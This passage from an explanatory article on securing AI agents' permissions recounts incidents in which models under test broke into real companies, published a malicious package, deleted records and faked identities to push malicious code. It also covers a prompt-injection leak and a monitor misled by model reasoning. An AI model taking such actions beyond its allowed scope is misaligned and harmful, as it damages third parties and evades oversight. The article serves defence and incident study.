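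GitHub has since released Agentic Workflows to all customers. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the standard protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant direct write permissions or add custom jobs. GitHub acknowledges this and describes both options as separate trust boundaries.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

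Unlike Noma's researchers, who knew what access they had granted, Anthropic did not know that some of its agents had internet access. This led to the four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments, and Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the connection had been left open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

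When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, it found and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

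These incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

Spot checks would probably have missed the six runs, because a random sample of 1,000 runs had only about a 4% chance of including one of them. Trying to reach an outside address from each environment before the tests began would have taken much less effort. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every internet path in advance and monitoring the logs during the tests.

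Even the large review was incomplete, because the AI agent's search it relied on missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

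Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still carried out attacks and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

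Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The improvement in newer models is useful, but a 30% rate would be far too high with an open connection.

OpenAI had a similar problem with the same testing partner. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models received internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company. An owner who relies on a supplier's sandbox therefore needs to test it too, because each company may assume the other has.

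### Internet access granted on purpose

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month that involved no such misunderstanding. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. They ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 harmful or unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

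In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but said that several came close to doing so and that preventing harm in those cases depended on people being alert.

No agent escaped the sandbox, and its settings were what AISI had intended. AISI had decided with earlier models that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and it did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. A test that checked the settings against AISI's intentions would have found nothing wrong, because such a test does not assess whether the intended settings are still appropriate.

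A mistake in the exercise made the agents' misbehaviour worse. In some runs, the prompt led agents to believe they could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

AISI found the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the first known action, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI acknowledges that a monitor designed for the exercise could have blocked the behaviour earlier.

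### Settings that take effect too early or too late

A correct setting can still fail if the software applies it at the wrong moment. In the most direct of Claude Code's three start-up flaws, a project's own settings took effect before the developer could answer the consent prompt.

Settings that arrive with a project are untrusted input until the user accepts them. Kiteworks describes a related flaw in OpenAI's Codex, in which the agent's output could redefine the boundary of its sandbox. Owners therefore need to keep the settings where neither the agent nor anyone who writes the material it reads can change them.

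GitHub's Agentic Workflows have the opposite problem. A maintainer writes a workflow in one file, and GitHub's software compiles it into a second file, which is what runs. Changes to the agent's instructions take effect on the next run, but changes to its permissions, tools or network rules take effect only after the maintainer recompiles the workflow. If a maintainer narrows the agent's permissions but forgets to recompile, the old permissions stay in force. GitHub recommends reading the compiled file to see exactly what will run.

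### How organisations configure agents

Loose settings appear to be common outside research tests. For example, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written broad approval rules.

Companies also seem to keep poor records of their agents' access. In a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by Kiteworks, fewer than one in four organisations had formal policies for creating and retiring the accounts and credentials that AI systems use. More than 16% did not track the creation of new ones. Without such records, an organisation would struggle to find a token like the one in GitLost.

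In the same survey, only 12% of respondents were highly confident that they could prevent an attack through a non-human identity. Many of the others may still have reasonable defences. The figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Kiteworks, which sells data security products, that roughly nine in ten security leaders admit they could not stop an attack like GitLost. The figure also measures confidence, which may have little to do with how an organisation has set its permissions.

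### What careful configuration involves

The owner should first list everything the agent reads, can reach and can change. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the underlying problem as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions reach and where its inputs come from. The list makes such a mismatch visible. It might show that the issue-sorting agent reads public issues and the project's code, can reach a package server and one repository, and can change the labels on a single issue. If the list also included a private repository, the maintainers would have to explain why.

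The list should cover actual credentials as well as declared permissions. GitLost's workflow declared only modest permissions in its settings file, but it got broad access from a token defined elsewhere.

The owner can then deny everything not on the list. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access in each case instead of granting it by default. Denying by default takes extra time at first because the agent will fail whenever the owner has forgotten something it needs. But these failures are usually visible and can be fixed, while an unnecessary permission may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

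Credentials should stay outside the agent's environment and have narrow permissions. In GitLost, the agent could not see the token, but it could still do everything the token allowed.

Before each deployment, the owner should test that forbidden actions fail. An ordinary script should attempt them from inside the sandbox, with the same credentials the agent will use. Asking the agent to try is less reliable, because a refusal may come from the model and not from the control. In GitLost, the refusal disappeared when the wording changed. The maintainers of the issue-sorting agent could run tests like these:

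| Forbidden action | Expected result | Failure it might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file in a private repository | Access denied | GitLost |
| Contact a public website that is not on the egress allowlist | No connection | Anthropic's test incidents |
| Reach the internet through the package server | No connection | OpenAI's Hugging Face incident |
| Send a harmless file to an approved service under a different account | Upload refused | The upload through Cowork's allowlist |
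| Change an issue other than the one that started the run | Change rejected | The cancelled gym booking |

The tests should run again whenever someone changes the agent's tools, tokens or settings, or a supplier changes the environment. They cover only the failures somebody has thought of. For example, a test for direct internet access would have passed in OpenAI's case, because the agents went through a shared package service.

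A control that blocks an action during normal use should alert someone. GitHub logs activity at the firewall, the gateway and the proxy that relays requests to the model, and records each item that the integrity filter removes. A busy public project would get too many alerts if every removed item triggered one, but blocked attempts to open a private repository are rare enough that each should trigger an alert.

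Alerts on refusals would not have caught GitLost, since every action in it was permitted. mcp.directory recommends an additional alert when a workflow reads a repository other than the one that started it. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which rely on a model's written reasoning, would have missed the attack by Mythos 5 because that reasoning led them to treat the model's actions as taking place only inside a simulation. Anthropic's monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the same behaviour.

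Owners also need to review allowlists and permissions on a schedule to catch lapses like the expired domain in ForcedLeak. AISI's incident suggests they should also do this whenever they switch to a more capable model, since a permission that was harmless with the old model may be harmful with the new one.

Finally, the owner should keep backups that the agent cannot reach. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 deleted records from a real company's systems and downloaded user data. A backup would have helped only with the deletion. The maintainers of the issue-sorting agent could save a copy of all labels before each run, so that a bad run would be easy to reverse.

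### Where official guidance differs

Government bodies have drawn somewhat different lessons from these incidents. AISI emphasises technical limits. It advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, to limit in advance how far it could go, and to monitor tests as they run. In its view, good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". After the gym incident, ASD, the Australian agency, recommended human approval, particularly for actions that affect other people.

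The difference is partly due to the settings. AISI's exercise ran 122 times with agents that took many steps, so a person could hardly have approved every step. The gym customer's agent had only a few important decisions to make. Approval also works better when something other than the agent enforces it. GitHub lets owners require a reviewer's consent before a workflow's changes take effect, and its infrastructure enforces the rule, so the agent cannot get an exception by arguing for one.

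Anthropic puts more weight on the model's own behaviour than AISI does. It has hardened its test environments and set new requirements for outside partners, but argues that secure infrastructure will always be only one layer of defence and that Claude should behave well when other layers fail. The positions are compatible but suggest different priorities. A company that deploys someone else's model can do little about the model's character, so it should probably follow AISI.

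How realistic a test should be also remains an open question. AISI plans to keep some internet access with finer controls, because a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk.

According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma recommends restricting permissions and public posts. Its advice to isolate user input from the agent's instructions before it reaches the model goes further than the official guidance. Systems such as FIDES and CaMeL come close to this isolation, but they complete fewer tasks. An owner can narrow a token's permissions today without adopting such a system.

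### Would safe defaults be enough?

Arguably, vendors should supply safe settings so that owners, most of whom are not security specialists, don't have to work through a checklist. GitHub's defaults support this argument. A new workflow cannot change a project directly or read other private repositories, and on a public project it sees only content from trusted people. Noma's workflow was able to leak the file because someone had added a token with broader access.

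Safe defaults protect particularly well against neglect, because they cover owners who never open the settings. But many owners change the defaults for good reasons. The issue-sorting agent, for example, cannot do its full job unless its maintainers lower the integrity level. AISI, which has far more security expertise than most owners, also changed the usual settings because its test required it.

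Vendors could do more to make such changes safer. GitHub could limit the default list of repositories to the one where the workflow runs, so that a broad token would not automatically give access to other repositories. It could also warn owners, or require a reviewer, when a workflow combines outsiders' text, private files and public comments. Enforcing the secrecy labels would protect even owners who ignored the warning.

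Organisations can also reduce the number of places where someone might make a mistake. GitHub lets a security team keep shared lists of blocked users, trusted users and approval labels that apply across many workflows. Maintainers then don't need to keep separate lists, but an error in a shared list would affect every workflow that uses it.

The owner would still have to decide which information is sensitive and which actions the agent needs, because the vendor cannot know either. For the issue-sorting agent, the maintainers might lower the integrity level so that the agent can read strangers' reports, and keep its token restricted to one public project.
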